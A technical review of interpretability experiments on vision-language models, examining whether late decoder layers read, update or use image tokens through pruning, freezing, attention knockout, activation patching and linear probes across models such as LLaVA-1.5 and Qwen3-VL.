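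They illustrate the effect with a toy model:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u, and f is a backup that outputs 0 when x equals u and outputs u otherwise. In the intact model, all of the output y comes from x. If we set x to 0, the backup outputs u and y stays the same. Removing x therefore has zero total effect, even though the direct effect of x, measured with everything else held constant, is the entire output.

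*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct word but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. This repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original contribution. Part of it needs no backup component, because the model divides its final state by that state's size. Removing one contribution tends to shrink the state, so the division amplifies what is left.

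These older results concern attention outputs in text-only models, so they show only that compensation is possible. Compensation should also be weaker after a late deletion, because fewer layers remain. But Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found it in a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They asked the model to name the object in an image, and replaced the states at the question positions with states from a photograph of a different object. The model still named the object in the original image in 96.7 per cent of cases, so it was getting its answer from the image positions. Yet accuracy didn't fall when they stopped the last position from attending to the image in any layer, because the question positions also held enough information to name the object and the model used that instead.

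This kind of compensation doesn't contradict the claim that late layers don't need to read the image, but it does contradict the stronger claim that they don't read it. An engineer who wants a faster model can ignore the distinction, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the model normally produces its answers.

### Telling the explanations apart

A small drop in performance could mean that the remaining tokens duplicate the deleted ones, that the text positions already held the information, that the benchmark does not measure what was damaged, or that other components compensated. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results in further experiments.

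To test whether the benchmark is too insensitive to detect the effect of deleting tokens, an experimenter can use questions that depend on one visible detail, such as the colour of a shirt, and check that the intact model's answer changes when the detail does. If the same deletion greatly reduces accuracy on these questions, the original benchmark was too insensitive.

If the loss is still small on such questions, the next step is to delete the remaining visual tokens at the same layer. The loss should jump if those tokens held copies of the information in the ones already deleted. If the loss stays near zero, the information must already be at the text positions, and removing all the visual tokens several layers earlier should hurt performance.

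Compensation is harder to separate from this early transfer, since a model can fall back on the text positions only if they already hold the information. To test which copy the intact model uses, an experimenter can keep every token in place and, after layer K, replace the image states with those from a photograph of a blue shirt. If the answer changes to "Blue", the later layers normally use the image states and switch to the text positions only when the image states are gone. If the answer stays "Yellow", the later layers were already relying on the text positions.

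### A large loss can mislead too

It is just as risky to conclude from a large drop in performance that the deleted tokens held needed information. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real input would produce. The model wasn't trained on such states, so it may behave erratically for reasons that have little to do with the information removed.

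Scores can fall sharply even when no information about the image is deleted. In FastV's experiments, captioning collapsed when Chen and colleagues deleted half the system prompt, which holds no such information. Renumbering errors also ruined scores in the localisation experiments, even though they left every patch in place.

Some visual tokens attract a lot of attention but contribute little. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that deleting them shifts the attention they received to similar tokens in the system prompt and barely changes the average score, which went from 52.7 to 52.8. So a shift in attention weight isn't enough by itself to explain a large drop in score.

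The OCRBench score of 5.2 after complete removal remains ambiguous. Freezing kept the score at 28.1, but it preserves both the visual information and the normal sequence length, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered. The same ambiguity affects the newer, 36-layer Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing all its visual tokens after layer 16 lowered OCRBench from 82.8 to 37.0 and even POPE from 89.1 to 73.9, while freezing them in 20 layers gave 73.9 on OCRBench and 89.0 on POPE.

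A better control would replace the image states after layer 16 with averages over many other images. This would keep the sequence length the same but remove the information about the particular image. If the OCRBench score still fell to about 5, missing information would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 28, the deletion itself must have caused most of the original drop.

### What each intervention tests

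| Intervention | What it changes | What else it may disturb | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial pruning | Deletes some visual tokens after layer K | Attention shifts to the remaining tokens, and the ranking may keep the wrong ones | Whether later layers need the deleted tokens, given the rest. A small loss supports none of the three claims |
| Complete removal | Deletes all visual tokens after layer K | The sequence becomes much shorter, and all attention goes to text positions | The reading claim for the layers after K |
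| Freezing or skipping | Stops updates at image positions in chosen layers | Later layers receive states from an earlier depth | The updating claim for those layers |
| Attention knockout | Blocks chosen connections in chosen layers | Attention shifts elsewhere, and other routes may take over | The reading claim, if it blocks text positions from attending to the image. Part of the updating claim, if it blocks attention between image positions |
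| Activation patching | Replaces states at chosen positions with those from another input | The model may receive a combination of states that never occurs naturally | Whether the answer uses information at those positions. At text positions, this is a first step towards testing the use claim |

Freezing the image states has produced good evidence for the updating claim. Luo and colleagues froze them after layer 24, so they stayed fixed through the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the last 12 of Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's score fell from 61.9 to 61.1 on GQA and from 58.2 to 57.2 on TextVQA. Qwen's score fell from 61.6 to 61.3 on GQA and rose from 80.0 to 80.1 on TextVQA. POPE and ScienceQA scores hardly changed in either model. These results don't support the reading claim, because the text positions could still attend to the frozen states.

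Luo and colleagues also estimated how much each layer's update at the image positions changes the state at the last prompt position. To first order, this influence is

δh = J · ΔV

where ΔV is the update and J describes how sensitive the last position's state is to small changes in the image states. In LLaVA-1.5, the updates became much larger after layer 24 while their influence kept falling. A layer can therefore change the image states a great deal without affecting the answer, so the size of an update is a poor measure of its usefulness. In the final layer the influence has to be zero, as Yuan and colleagues note, because no later layer can read the result.

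Effects found in separate interventions can't always be chained together. Suppose that blocking attention to the image in layer 25 changes the state at the word "shirt", and that overwriting that state changes the answer. It doesn't follow that the answer depends on attention to the image in layer 25. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save his life. To test whether the answer depends on the attention, an experimenter has to block the attention and measure the effect on the answer.

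### Why deleting image tokens can't test the use claim

If T is the set of text states that remain after complete removal at layer K, and g stands for all the later layers, then

answer = g(T)

A small loss shows that g can produce the right answer from T. It leaves open how much work g does to get there.

Two models could both answer "Yellow" after losing their image tokens at layer 21. In one, T already contains the finished answer, and the late layers only pass it on. In the other, T contains the colours of both the shirt and the trousers, and the late layers have to select the right one. The loss from deletion is zero in both models, but the use claim is true only of the first. A large loss would suggest that the late layers also need something from the image positions, but it wouldn't show what they do with the information already at the text positions.

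Testing the use claim therefore requires an intervention at text positions. In LLaVA-1.5, Yuan and colleagues froze either the text states or the image states in one layer at a time and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Freezing the text states had the larger effect in every layer, and the final layer was among those that mattered most. This shows that late layers do necessary work at text positions, but that work might have nothing to do with vision, since any language model has to turn its internal states into words.

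A control could help to separate work specific to visual information from work that the model would also do for text. The experimenter would ask the same question about an object's colour with a photograph and with a written description containing the same facts, and skip the same late layers at the text positions each time. If skipping them harmed the answers more with the photograph, that would suggest that those layers do necessary work specific to visual information. Equal harm would not show whether the layers select the colour or only turn a finished answer into a word.

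## What do more selective interventions show about late layers?

Deleting a visual token stops updates to its state and prevents both the other image positions and the text positions from attending to it. Attention knockout, layer skipping and activation patching can disrupt one of these processes and leave the others working. For short answers about objects and their relations, these methods support both the updating claim and the reading claim for roughly the last third of the decoder. They also show that a model can read the image positions in late layers even when it doesn't need to, and that the route information takes depends on the model and the prompt.

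### Describing an image through the question positions

In 2024, Kaduri and colleagues asked two models to describe about 80 photographs while blocking chosen attention connections. The larger model, InternVL2-76B, has 80 decoder layers. GPT-4 listed the objects in each model's normal description and in the one it wrote under the block, and the researchers scored the match as

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

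where TP counts the objects in both descriptions, FN those only in the normal one, and FP those only in the new one. If a new description shares three objects with the normal one, omits six and invents three, it scores 0.4. Even a good match averages only about 0.8, mainly because GPT-4 identifies objects inconsistently.

InternVL2-76B still scored 0.4 when generated tokens couldn't attend to the image in any layer. Visual information could then reach the description only through the question positions, but this was enough for the model to name the main objects. When the researchers blocked the question positions instead, the score fell to zero. The model replied that it couldn't describe images, even though its generated tokens could still attend to every patch.

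Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the question positions hold an essential summary of the image. But the model may score zero because question positions without image information resemble those of a prompt with no image, so it answers as if there were none. The score would then be weak evidence of how much image information those positions normally hold.

The model needed the image mainly in the middle of the decoder. Blocking attention to the image from layer 40 of 80 onwards hardly changed the descriptions. Allowing that attention only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the decoder, gave scores between 0.75 and 0.81. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed it over a larger share of its layers, from about layer 4 to layer 20 of 32, which the researchers think is because the model is smaller.

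However, this measure ignores attributes, so describing a yellow shirt as blue would not lower the score. Small objects, including a bagel, a smartphone and a tube of toothpaste, also disappeared from the descriptions when the model had to rely on the question positions.

To trace such details, Kaduri and colleagues took 231 objects that InternVL2-76B normally described but left out under the block. They checked whether, in the normal run, attention from the words for each object peaked within one patch of it. It did for 72.8 per cent of the objects in layers 30 to 40, but for at most 34.2 per cent in any later group of ten layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share was highest in layers 16 to 24, at about 60 per cent, and fell to 20.9 per cent in the last four layers.

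The model therefore seems to fetch fine details from the matching patches when it writes about them. This limits what the first experiment shows, because the summary in the question positions is far from a complete copy of the image. Another of their experiments shows how much it leaves out. InternVL2-76B processed an image with the instruction to describe it, and then answered yes-or-no questions from MME using only part of what it had stored:

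| What the new question could attend to | Existence | Colour | Scene | Average of ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image, processed afresh | 98.3 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| The old instruction and 5% of the image tokens | 91.7 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| The old instruction only | 56.7 | 46.7 | 73.5 | 61.0 |

With the old instruction alone, the model could often identify the kind of scene but identified colour no better than chance. The old instruction didn't ask for a colour, so question positions may still be able to hold one.

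### Separating updating from reading

Kaduri's blocks test only the reading of image states, because those states continue to change as usual. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of block with layer skipping, which both blocks reading and passes the image states through the chosen layers unchanged.

If skipping does more harm than knockout over the same layers, the extra harm comes from the missing updates. If skipping does no harm, neither the reading nor the updates in those layers were necessary.

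They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers), LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (36 layers) and InternVL2-8B (32 layers) on 2,000 examples from each of six benchmarks, including GQA, MME and VQAv2. They scaled the results so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with no image scores 0:

score = (A_changed − A_no image) / (A_intact − A_no image)

Skipping the first six layers left all three models above 0.9, but skipping roughly the first half of the layers brought them down to the level of a model with no image.

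Skipping only five consecutive layers at a time did the most harm around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 16 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2. It did no harm at the start or end of the decoder.

In OneVision, blocking text positions from the image between about layers 6 and 12 had no effect, but skipping updates to the image states in those layers greatly lowered performance. The image states must therefore have changed in ways that later layers needed, before any text position had to read them. The updating claim would then be wrong about these layers, although it may still be right about OneVision's late ones. In LLaVA, performance fell over the same layers under both interventions, so updating and reading appear to happen together.

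The harmless windows at the end support both claims, but each covers only five layers, less than a sixth of the decoder. If text positions can't attend to the image in layers 22 to 26 of 32, they may still get the necessary information from it in layers 27 to 32. Only the final window has no later layers that could compensate. Palacios and colleagues also found that models tolerate the loss of small windows in the second half of the decoder on purely textual tasks. Windows there may be harmless partly because late layers duplicate each other's work, whatever the input.

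A training experiment also suggests that the middle layers matter most for processing images. LLaVA-1.5 normally learns to handle images in two stages, and the second changes all the language model's weights. Palacios and colleagues changed only layers 6 to 16 in the second stage, and the model reached 98.9 per cent of its performance with full training. Changing all the other layers instead gave 93.7 per cent. For OneVision, training only layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4 per cent, compared with 98.0 per cent for training the other layers.

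The late layers can thus work well with weights learned from text alone. This result doesn't test the use claim, because these layers may still select a colour or compare two objects, as a language model does with facts it has read.

### Masking an image and leaving it out give different results

An intervention meant to remove one route can damage something else. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, in *Unmasking the functionality of early layers in VLMs*, compared two ways of keeping the image out of the early layers of LLaVA-1.5. In the first, they masked attention to and from the visual tokens, which still passed through the layers. In the second, they ran the early layers on the text alone and inserted the visual tokens afterwards. These are the percentages of correct answers on Visual7W, a set of questions about photographs with four options each:

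| Early layers affected | 7B, masked | 7B, skipped | 13B, masked | 13B, skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 57.9 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| First 4 | 37.0 | 54.9 | 37.8 | 78.8 |
| First 8 | 31.6 | 35.7 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| First 12 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 43.3 |

In both conditions, the text positions received nothing from the image in the first four layers. Masking those layers lowered the 7B model's score by 20.9 points, while skipping them lowered it by only 3.0. Most of the harm from masking must therefore have another cause. Hartman and colleagues found that masking left the model's states much less similar to the normal ones than skipping did. Under masking, the visual tokens had gone through four layers without their usual attention and reached layer 5 in an unusual state.

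They also gave the 7B and 13B models an unrelated image and, at a chosen layer, replaced its states with those of the correct image. Accuracy began to fall only when they made the replacement after about layer 7, so letting the text positions attend to the wrong image up to that depth had little effect.

The skipping results show that LLaVA can do without the image until about layer 5 if the image is then restored. A loss from deleting the image after layer 2 therefore doesn't show that layer 3 needs it. Most of the loss from early deletion must come from the middle layers.

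Blocking attention among image positions can leave damaged image states in the model, which complete removal can't do because it leaves no image states. This damage may explain part of why LLaVA-1.5-7B's boxes got worse when Huang and colleagues blocked that attention in late layers. Copying the image states unchanged through the same layers would help show whether the boxes got worse because they need late updates to those states or because the block damaged them.

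### A model can use a route it doesn't need

Knockout has a more general limit, which Salazar and colleagues make the centre of their argument. As their object-naming test showed, a model that loses one route may switch to another. To find out which route the model normally uses, they patch in states from a second image that calls for a different answer, and measure how far the answer follows:

restoration = [P(new answer, patched) − P(new answer, original)] / [P(new answer, second image) − P(new answer, original)]

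Each P is the probability the model assigns to the second image's answer. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means the model responded as if it had received the second image. The main tests use Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 decoder layers, and three tasks with one-word answers: naming an object, giving its position relative to another object, and giving its position in the picture. The last task requires only a word such as "left", so it is much easier than drawing a box.

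The table compares patching and knockout on photographs. For patching, the researchers replaced the states at the question positions in every layer and kept the original picture at the image positions. For knockout, they blocked one connection in every layer and recorded the change in accuracy.

| Task | Answers that followed the patched question positions | Last position blocked from image | Question positions blocked from image |
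|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of one object | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

For relations, the visual information moved from the image positions to the question positions in the middle layers. After that, patching the image positions no longer changed the answer. This is better evidence that the model had stopped reading the image positions than showing that image tokens can be deleted without harm, because patching kept every token in place and the model could have used the new image states if it still read them.

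When the model named an object, patching the image positions changed the answer throughout the network, while patching the question positions had no effect at any single layer. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the last position reads the object's identity directly from the image positions in later layers.

To confirm that the question positions could take over without that connection, the researchers gave the model random noise as its image and inserted the question states from a run on the real photograph. The model then correctly named the object in 81.9 per cent of the cases it had got right before. For relations and positions, the figures were 94.9 and 95.8 per cent.

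The two routes reconcile some earlier results. In knockout experiments, Neo and colleagues found that information about objects goes straight from the image to the last position, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it passes through the question.

In these patching tests, the image positions and question positions point to different answers, so the results show only which of them determines the model's answer when they conflict. Both may contribute when they agree, as in normal use.

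The main route also depends on the prompt and the picture. With the same task and pictures, patching the question positions started to change the model's answers in the middle layers when the prompt listed the possible objects. This supports the suggestion that listing the options lets text positions collect evidence early. That would help explain why removing LLaVA's visual tokens after layer 16 lowered scores only on the benchmarks with free answers.

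To locate one object, the model used the question positions on photographs but the image positions on simple drawings of a single shape. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model first has to find the object the question is about. Rewording a prompt without changing the task did not cause such a switch. On each of the three tasks, the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL favored the same positions.

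### The same layer number can mean different things

LLaVA-1.5-7B depends on its question positions more than newer models do. When Salazar and colleagues blocked these positions from the image, its accuracy at naming drawn shapes fell from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as its score without an image. The same block did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL3.5-4B. But patching suggests that LLaVA also normally names objects by reading the image positions directly. As with Kaduri's descriptions, a model may need its question positions to detect that there is an image, even if it gets the answer from elsewhere. In that case, knockout would overstate how much of the answer passes through the question positions.

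Models also differ in where visual information enters the decoder. LLaVA-1.5 receives all its visual information before decoder layer 1. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which takes additional features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the image positions in the first three decoder layers. Deleting visual tokens "after layer 2" in this model removes them before the last set of features is added, so text positions cannot get those features from them.

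An early deletion in Qwen3-VL is therefore harsher than the same deletion in LLaVA, because it also withholds part of the input. If freezing or skipping image states in the first three layers discards the added features, the harm could come from the missing input rather than from missing decoder updates. Even a patch at layer 1 can produce a mixture of two images unless the experimenter also replaces the later features. These problems don't affect tests that start in the last third of the decoder, because all the features have been added long before then.

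Relative depth is a better guide than layer number, but models still differ. The five-layer window where intervention does the most harm is centred about a quarter of the way through LLaVA-1.5-7B and nearly halfway through OneVision-4B. A rule such as "remove the image at half depth" would leave OneVision far fewer layers past that point to finish processing the image.

### Measuring the information in each layer

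*How Vision Becomes Language* (February 2026) approaches the question with a method called partial information decomposition. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, it averages the states at the image positions into one vector, V, and those at the question positions into another, L. It then estimates how much they reveal about the answer Y and divides the total into four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

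R is information that both vectors contain, U_V is information only in the image vector, U_L is information only in the question vector, and S is information available only from the two together. On six kinds of GQA question, U_V declined with depth, while U_L began rising sharply around layer 19 of 32 and made up about 82 per cent of the total by the last layer. The paper presents this as support for its view that visual evidence moves into the question positions.

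The pattern fits the other experiments, but the measurements are unreliable. The totals for LLaVA-1.5-7B average about 22 bits. If Y were a choice among separate answers, it would need over four million options to contain that much information. *How Vision Becomes Language* warns against trusting the absolute values. Its abstract puts S below 2 per cent, but its final-layer figures exceed that on every task and average nearly 6 per cent. Averaging 576 image positions could also easily hide a detail that only a few patches contain.

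Its one intervention raises a more serious doubt about what U_L measures. The researchers blocked the question positions of LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image in all 32 layers. If U_L measured visual evidence that had moved into the question, it should have fallen sharply. Instead, it rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits on questions about relations, and on the other five tasks it either rose or fell by at most 3.3 per cent. The paper attributes such rises to compensation, but the question positions had no visual information to compensate with unless some unblocked position passed it on. U_L must largely reflect something else, such as how well the question alone predicts the answer. The late rise in U_L is therefore weak evidence that question positions hold visual information, and it doesn't test what the late layers need.

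### Questions about the order of events

Most of these results concern single pictures, but Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B on 100 videos, each sampled as 16 frames. The models had to choose between a correct Italian description and one with a small error. The errors were about where something was, why something happened, or when it happened, with a separate set of 1,600 pairs for each kind.

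Blocking the whole written prompt's access to the video removed most of the video's benefit. On questions about causes, Qwen's accuracy fell from 81 per cent to about 65.5 per cent, close to the 62 per cent it scored without the video. Blocking only the answer positions changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points for either model on any set. Access to the video mattered more for the two descriptions than for the instruction to choose between them, and within the descriptions, nouns were consistently among the words for which it mattered most. This again suggests that text positions collect visual information when the prompt spells out the alternatives.

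On questions about timing, by contrast, both models scored below chance, at 43 and 44 per cent, and verbs depended more on the video than in the other sets. When Testa and colleagues applied the output matrix after each layer, the models often seemed to rank the correct description higher at first and switched to the wrong one only in late layers. This might suggest that late layers still process visual information about the order of events.

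The evidence for this is weak, because wording explains much of the failure. Pairs that used "while" made up about a third of the set, and the models got only 13 and 17 per cent of them right. Accuracy on the whole timing set rose to 77 and 73 per cent when the models had to answer with just the letter A or B. A change to the wrong description in the late layers could therefore come from the language model's bias toward certain phrases.

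The blocks also covered every layer at once, so they can't show at which layers a model used the video. At layer 23 of LLaVA-OneVision, the correct description became more probable when the answer positions couldn't attend to the video. Testa and colleagues suggest that the model still depends on direct access to the video there, but it is hard to take an increase after blocking as a sign that this access was useful. Blocking attention only in the last third of the layers, with letter answers, would test whether questions about timing need late access.

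### Where the two claims hold

For short answers about objects, attributes and relations, the claim that image states no longer need updating holds for about the last third of the decoder. In three models, Palacios and colleagues found final windows of layers where intervening did no harm, which agrees with the small losses Luo and colleagues found when they froze late image states. The claim doesn't extend to the middle of the decoder, where OneVision's image states must change before the text tokens attend to them.

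The reading claim is best supported for relations between objects, because patching shows that Qwen3-VL-4B stops using the image positions after the middle layers. When a model names an object without listed options, its late layers do read the image, but the model can still name the object if they can't. When describing images, InternVL2-76B can name most objects even if it loses access to the image about halfway through its layers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B can do so if it loses access after about layer 20 of 32. The score ignores colours and other attributes, so it is uncertain whether the descriptions preserve them as well.

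Box coordinates are the main exception. Blocking text positions from attending to the image in the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B made its box coordinates much less accurate. The masking problem that Hartman and colleagues found can't easily explain this, because the block left the updates at the image positions intact. For tasks that involve reading text in images, freezing supports the updating claim, but the reading claim still lacks a comparable test. Removing the image halfway through the decoder sharply lowers scores on these tasks, but this doesn't show whether the model needs the image in the last third or only in the layers just after the middle.

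## Why can probes still find visual detail in deep layers?

A probe can recover a visual detail from a late layer because earlier processing encoded it and nothing has erased it since, even though the late layer may not use it. Deleting the image tokens at that layer may therefore have little effect on the model's performance, even when a probe can still read the detail from them.

### Why old information stays in the state

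Each layer adds to the vector at a position. If u(i, k) is everything that layer k adds at image position i, the vector after a later layer m is

h(i, m) = h(i, ℓ) + Σₖ u(i, k), for k from ℓ + 1 to m

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, w · h, so its score is

w · h(i, m) = w · h(i, ℓ) + Σₖ w · u(i, k)

The first term remains in the sum no matter how many layers follow. The probe fails only if the later additions cancel that term or vary enough to obscure it.

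Suppose that after layer 10 of 32, a probe's score at a shirt patch is +3 for a yellow shirt and −3 for a blue one. Each of the remaining 22 layers then adds a random amount to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Together these additions have a standard deviation of about 1.4 (0.3 × √22). After layer 32, the sign of the score therefore still gives the right colour about 98 per cent of the time, even if no layer after the tenth uses the colour.

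Layers don't update the image states at random, but researchers usually train a new probe for each layer, which makes information from earlier layers easier to find. If a layer rotates all the image states in the same way, the probe trained on its output learns the rotated direction.

A visual detail is also likely to persist after the model last uses it, because training does little to remove it. Changing a state that no later layer uses doesn't affect the answer. The detail can still be lost, though, because each layer applies the same weights at image and text positions, and weights that are useful for text may scramble the image states.

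### The last layer can't use its own output at image positions

For the last layer, a proof is possible. A model with L layers predicts the next token from the last position, n:

logits = W · norm(h(n, L))

Here norm is a rescaling step and W is the output matrix. The last layer computes h(n, L) using only the states that enter it, h(j, L−1), and its own additions at position n. Its output at an image position, h(i, L), therefore can't affect the prediction. h(i, L) can't affect later words either, because new tokens attend to keys and values that the model computed from h(i, L−1).

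An experimenter could therefore replace every image state after the last layer with zeros without changing the answer. Even if a probe reads the shirt's colour from those states with 99 per cent accuracy, that copy of the colour can't be why the model answered "Yellow".

An image state after layer ℓ has L − ℓ layers left that could read it. In a 32-layer model, that is 22 layers after layer 10 and four after layer 28. Probe accuracy doesn't have to drop as fewer layers remain. But the proof covers only the last layer's output, so we need an intervention to show whether the model still uses the image states a few layers earlier.

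### What probes find at image positions

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained linear probes on the 32-layer LLaVA-NeXT-7B. At a given layer, they averaged the states at all the image positions and trained a probe to classify the picture into one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The probes performed well throughout the decoder, about as well as classifiers trained on the representations of self-supervised image encoders.

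The class of the main object is coarse information, and averaging across the visual tokens discards where things are. A probe that identifies a goldfish from this average doesn't show that late layers preserve the fish's position or the writing on its bowl.

In September 2026, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested a property that the picture itself didn't show. They collected images of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas, and converted them to greyscale. They then trained probes to predict the typical colour from ten options, using the average image state at each decoder layer of three models. Separate probes identified the object. The table compares the best decoder layer for each probe with the models' own answers to direct questions:

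| | Molmo-7B | mPLUG-Owl | PaliGemma-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical colour, probe | 42.7% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Typical colour, model's answer | 44.5% | 25.6% | 4.1% |
| Object, probe | 59.7% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| Object, model's answer | 53.0% | 57.1% | 61.3% |

Always guessing the most common colour would score about 14 per cent, so the probe's accuracy indicates that PaliGemma's image positions contained a good deal of information about typical colour. Yet the model almost never gave the right colour when asked, possibly for reasons other than missing information, such as a bias towards certain words. The researchers did not intervene on the states, so their results show that a linear probe can recover the information, but not whether the models use it.

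### Checking what a probe has found

A detail that a probe finds at layer 30 may already have been present before the language model's first layer. To check, a researcher can run the same kind of probe on the image encoder and on the vectors that enter the language model. If those probes are just as accurate, the result at layer 30 is not evidence that the language model has processed the detail.

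In mPLUG-Owl, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva found that linear probes recognized objects poorly from the image encoder's output but much better from the output of the component that connects the encoder to the language model. The first decoder layer barely changed the result, so most of the improvement happened before the language model. The connecting component receives the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must already have contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract well.

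A later decoder layer can make a visual detail easier to read, or add general knowledge such as the usual colour of bananas, but it can't recover a fact about the picture that the encoder has discarded. Probe accuracy can therefore rise because the format of the information has changed.

Probes do suggest that the language model does some work on location. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found, as Chien and colleagues did, that a patch's position has largely faded by the end of the image encoder. Position was also hard to read on entry to the language model, but the projector preserved strong signals for the image's four corners. The paper suggests that the language model uses these signals to work out where each row of patches begins and ends. That would be a useful update at image positions, but it could happen before the late layers.

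A probe can also succeed by solving an easier problem than the researcher intended. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the colour of node A in diagrams with several lettered nodes. At first, some probes reached 100 per cent by giving the colour of whatever node their patch contained, regardless of whether it was node A. The researchers then added training diagrams with no node A, for which the correct output was "not applicable". This forced the probes to identify the node as well as its colour.

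The canonical-colour study had to rule out other shortcuts. The researchers tested the colour probes on kinds of object that were missing from the training set, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow. With blank images, accuracy stayed near the 14 per cent baseline. In a separate check on image encoders, they converted pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to greyscale. Probes could predict the object's usual colour but not the colour it had been given. Some of this signal may still come from recognising the kind of object, which the researchers treat as part of what they are studying.

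Some readouts need no trained probe. *Encoded but Unused* projects the states at image positions into the language model's vocabulary and ranks the words that each state supports. Without training, this method can't learn a shortcut from examples, but it can miss information that doesn't correspond to words. Linear probes can also miss a detail if it is present in a form that only a more complex classifier could recover. A low score from either method is therefore weak evidence that the detail is gone.

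### Readable but unused, and used but hard to read

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared what probes could read with what affected the answer. They studied an image classifier, not a vision-language model, and fine-tuned it to count between one and ten objects. The classifier is a 12-layer vision transformer. Besides the image patches, it has an extra position called the CLS token, which gathers information from the whole picture.

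Huang and Chang used 1,000 synthetic images containing black squares, each filling one patch, and black rectangles, each filling three. The model counted the objects correctly in every test image. In one experiment, they paired an image of a square and a rectangle with a copy without the rectangle. The model counted two objects in the first and one in the second. They then copied states between the two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how the scores for "two" and "one" changed.

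Copying the rectangle's state into the image without it changed the model's count from one to two, and copying the state of the empty patches over the rectangle in the other image changed the count from two to one. Both interventions worked only in early layers. One would expect this if the model first processes each patch separately and combines the results later.

The square gave a stranger result, because copying its state between runs changed the model's count even though the square was in both images. In the middle layers, copying the state from the two-object run made the model count two, and copying it from the one-object run made the model count one. The square's state must have contained information about the rest of the picture.

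Yet in those layers, linear probes could decode the total count from object patches only weakly. In the final layers, the same kind of probe exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on object patches, but copying the patches' states no longer changed the answer. A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have picked one where those patches had no effect on the answer.

Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token's state changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still adding information from the object patches to the CLS token. Those patches kept their original states, so attention could restore the original count after the copy. The lack of an effect in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the information there was useless.

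The middle-layer patches did not contain an exact copy of the total either. In another test, Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's state from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle. At layers 7 and 8, numbered from zero, the count rose from one to two but never reached three. A similar test with four objects raised the count to two at layers 6 to 8 and had no effect at layers 9 to 11. So a state can move the answer in the right direction even when a probe can't recover the exact number from it.

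The classifier's design explains part of the final-layer result. If the classifier takes its answer from the CLS token, object patches can't affect that answer after the last layer. But in the four-object test, their effect had already disappeared by layer 9, so the design doesn't fully explain the result.

Huang and Chang found the same patterns across 20 pairs of images, but only in one trained model and with very simple pictures. They call their account of how the count moves between positions preliminary. The classifier has no causal mask, unlike the language model in LLaVA. The experiment shows that decodability and causal effect can differ in a transformer, but not how often they differ in vision-language models.

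### Corrupting the states that probes can read

Yoshida and colleagues made a similar comparison in vision-language models in their March 2026 diagram study. They worked mainly with the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-8B and repeated the experiments on three other models. Their synthetic diagrams contained five lettered nodes connected by arrows. The questions covered 11 properties, such as the shape of node A or the colour of the arrow between A and B.

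At image positions, probe accuracy was nearly the same on entry to the language model as at the end of the image encoder. It then changed little from layer to layer, and the probes continued to read each property from largely the same patches. The language model seems to have carried most of this information forward without making it much easier or harder to read.

To test whether the model used these states, the researchers corrupted them at three depths:

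1. They selected every image position where the probe scored better than chance.
2. They replaced the states there with one average state, calculated over all the diagrams and positions in the test set.
3. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen image positions.
4. They compared the model's accuracy under the two interventions.

The table shows the results for questions about a node's shape. A value of −52.0 means that corrupting the positions chosen by the probe left accuracy 52.0 points lower than corrupting random positions did.

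| Model | On entry to the language model | Halfway through | Just before the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −52.0 | −10.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −48.2 | −36.8 | −0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −5.7 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | −25.1 | −3.9 | 0.0 |

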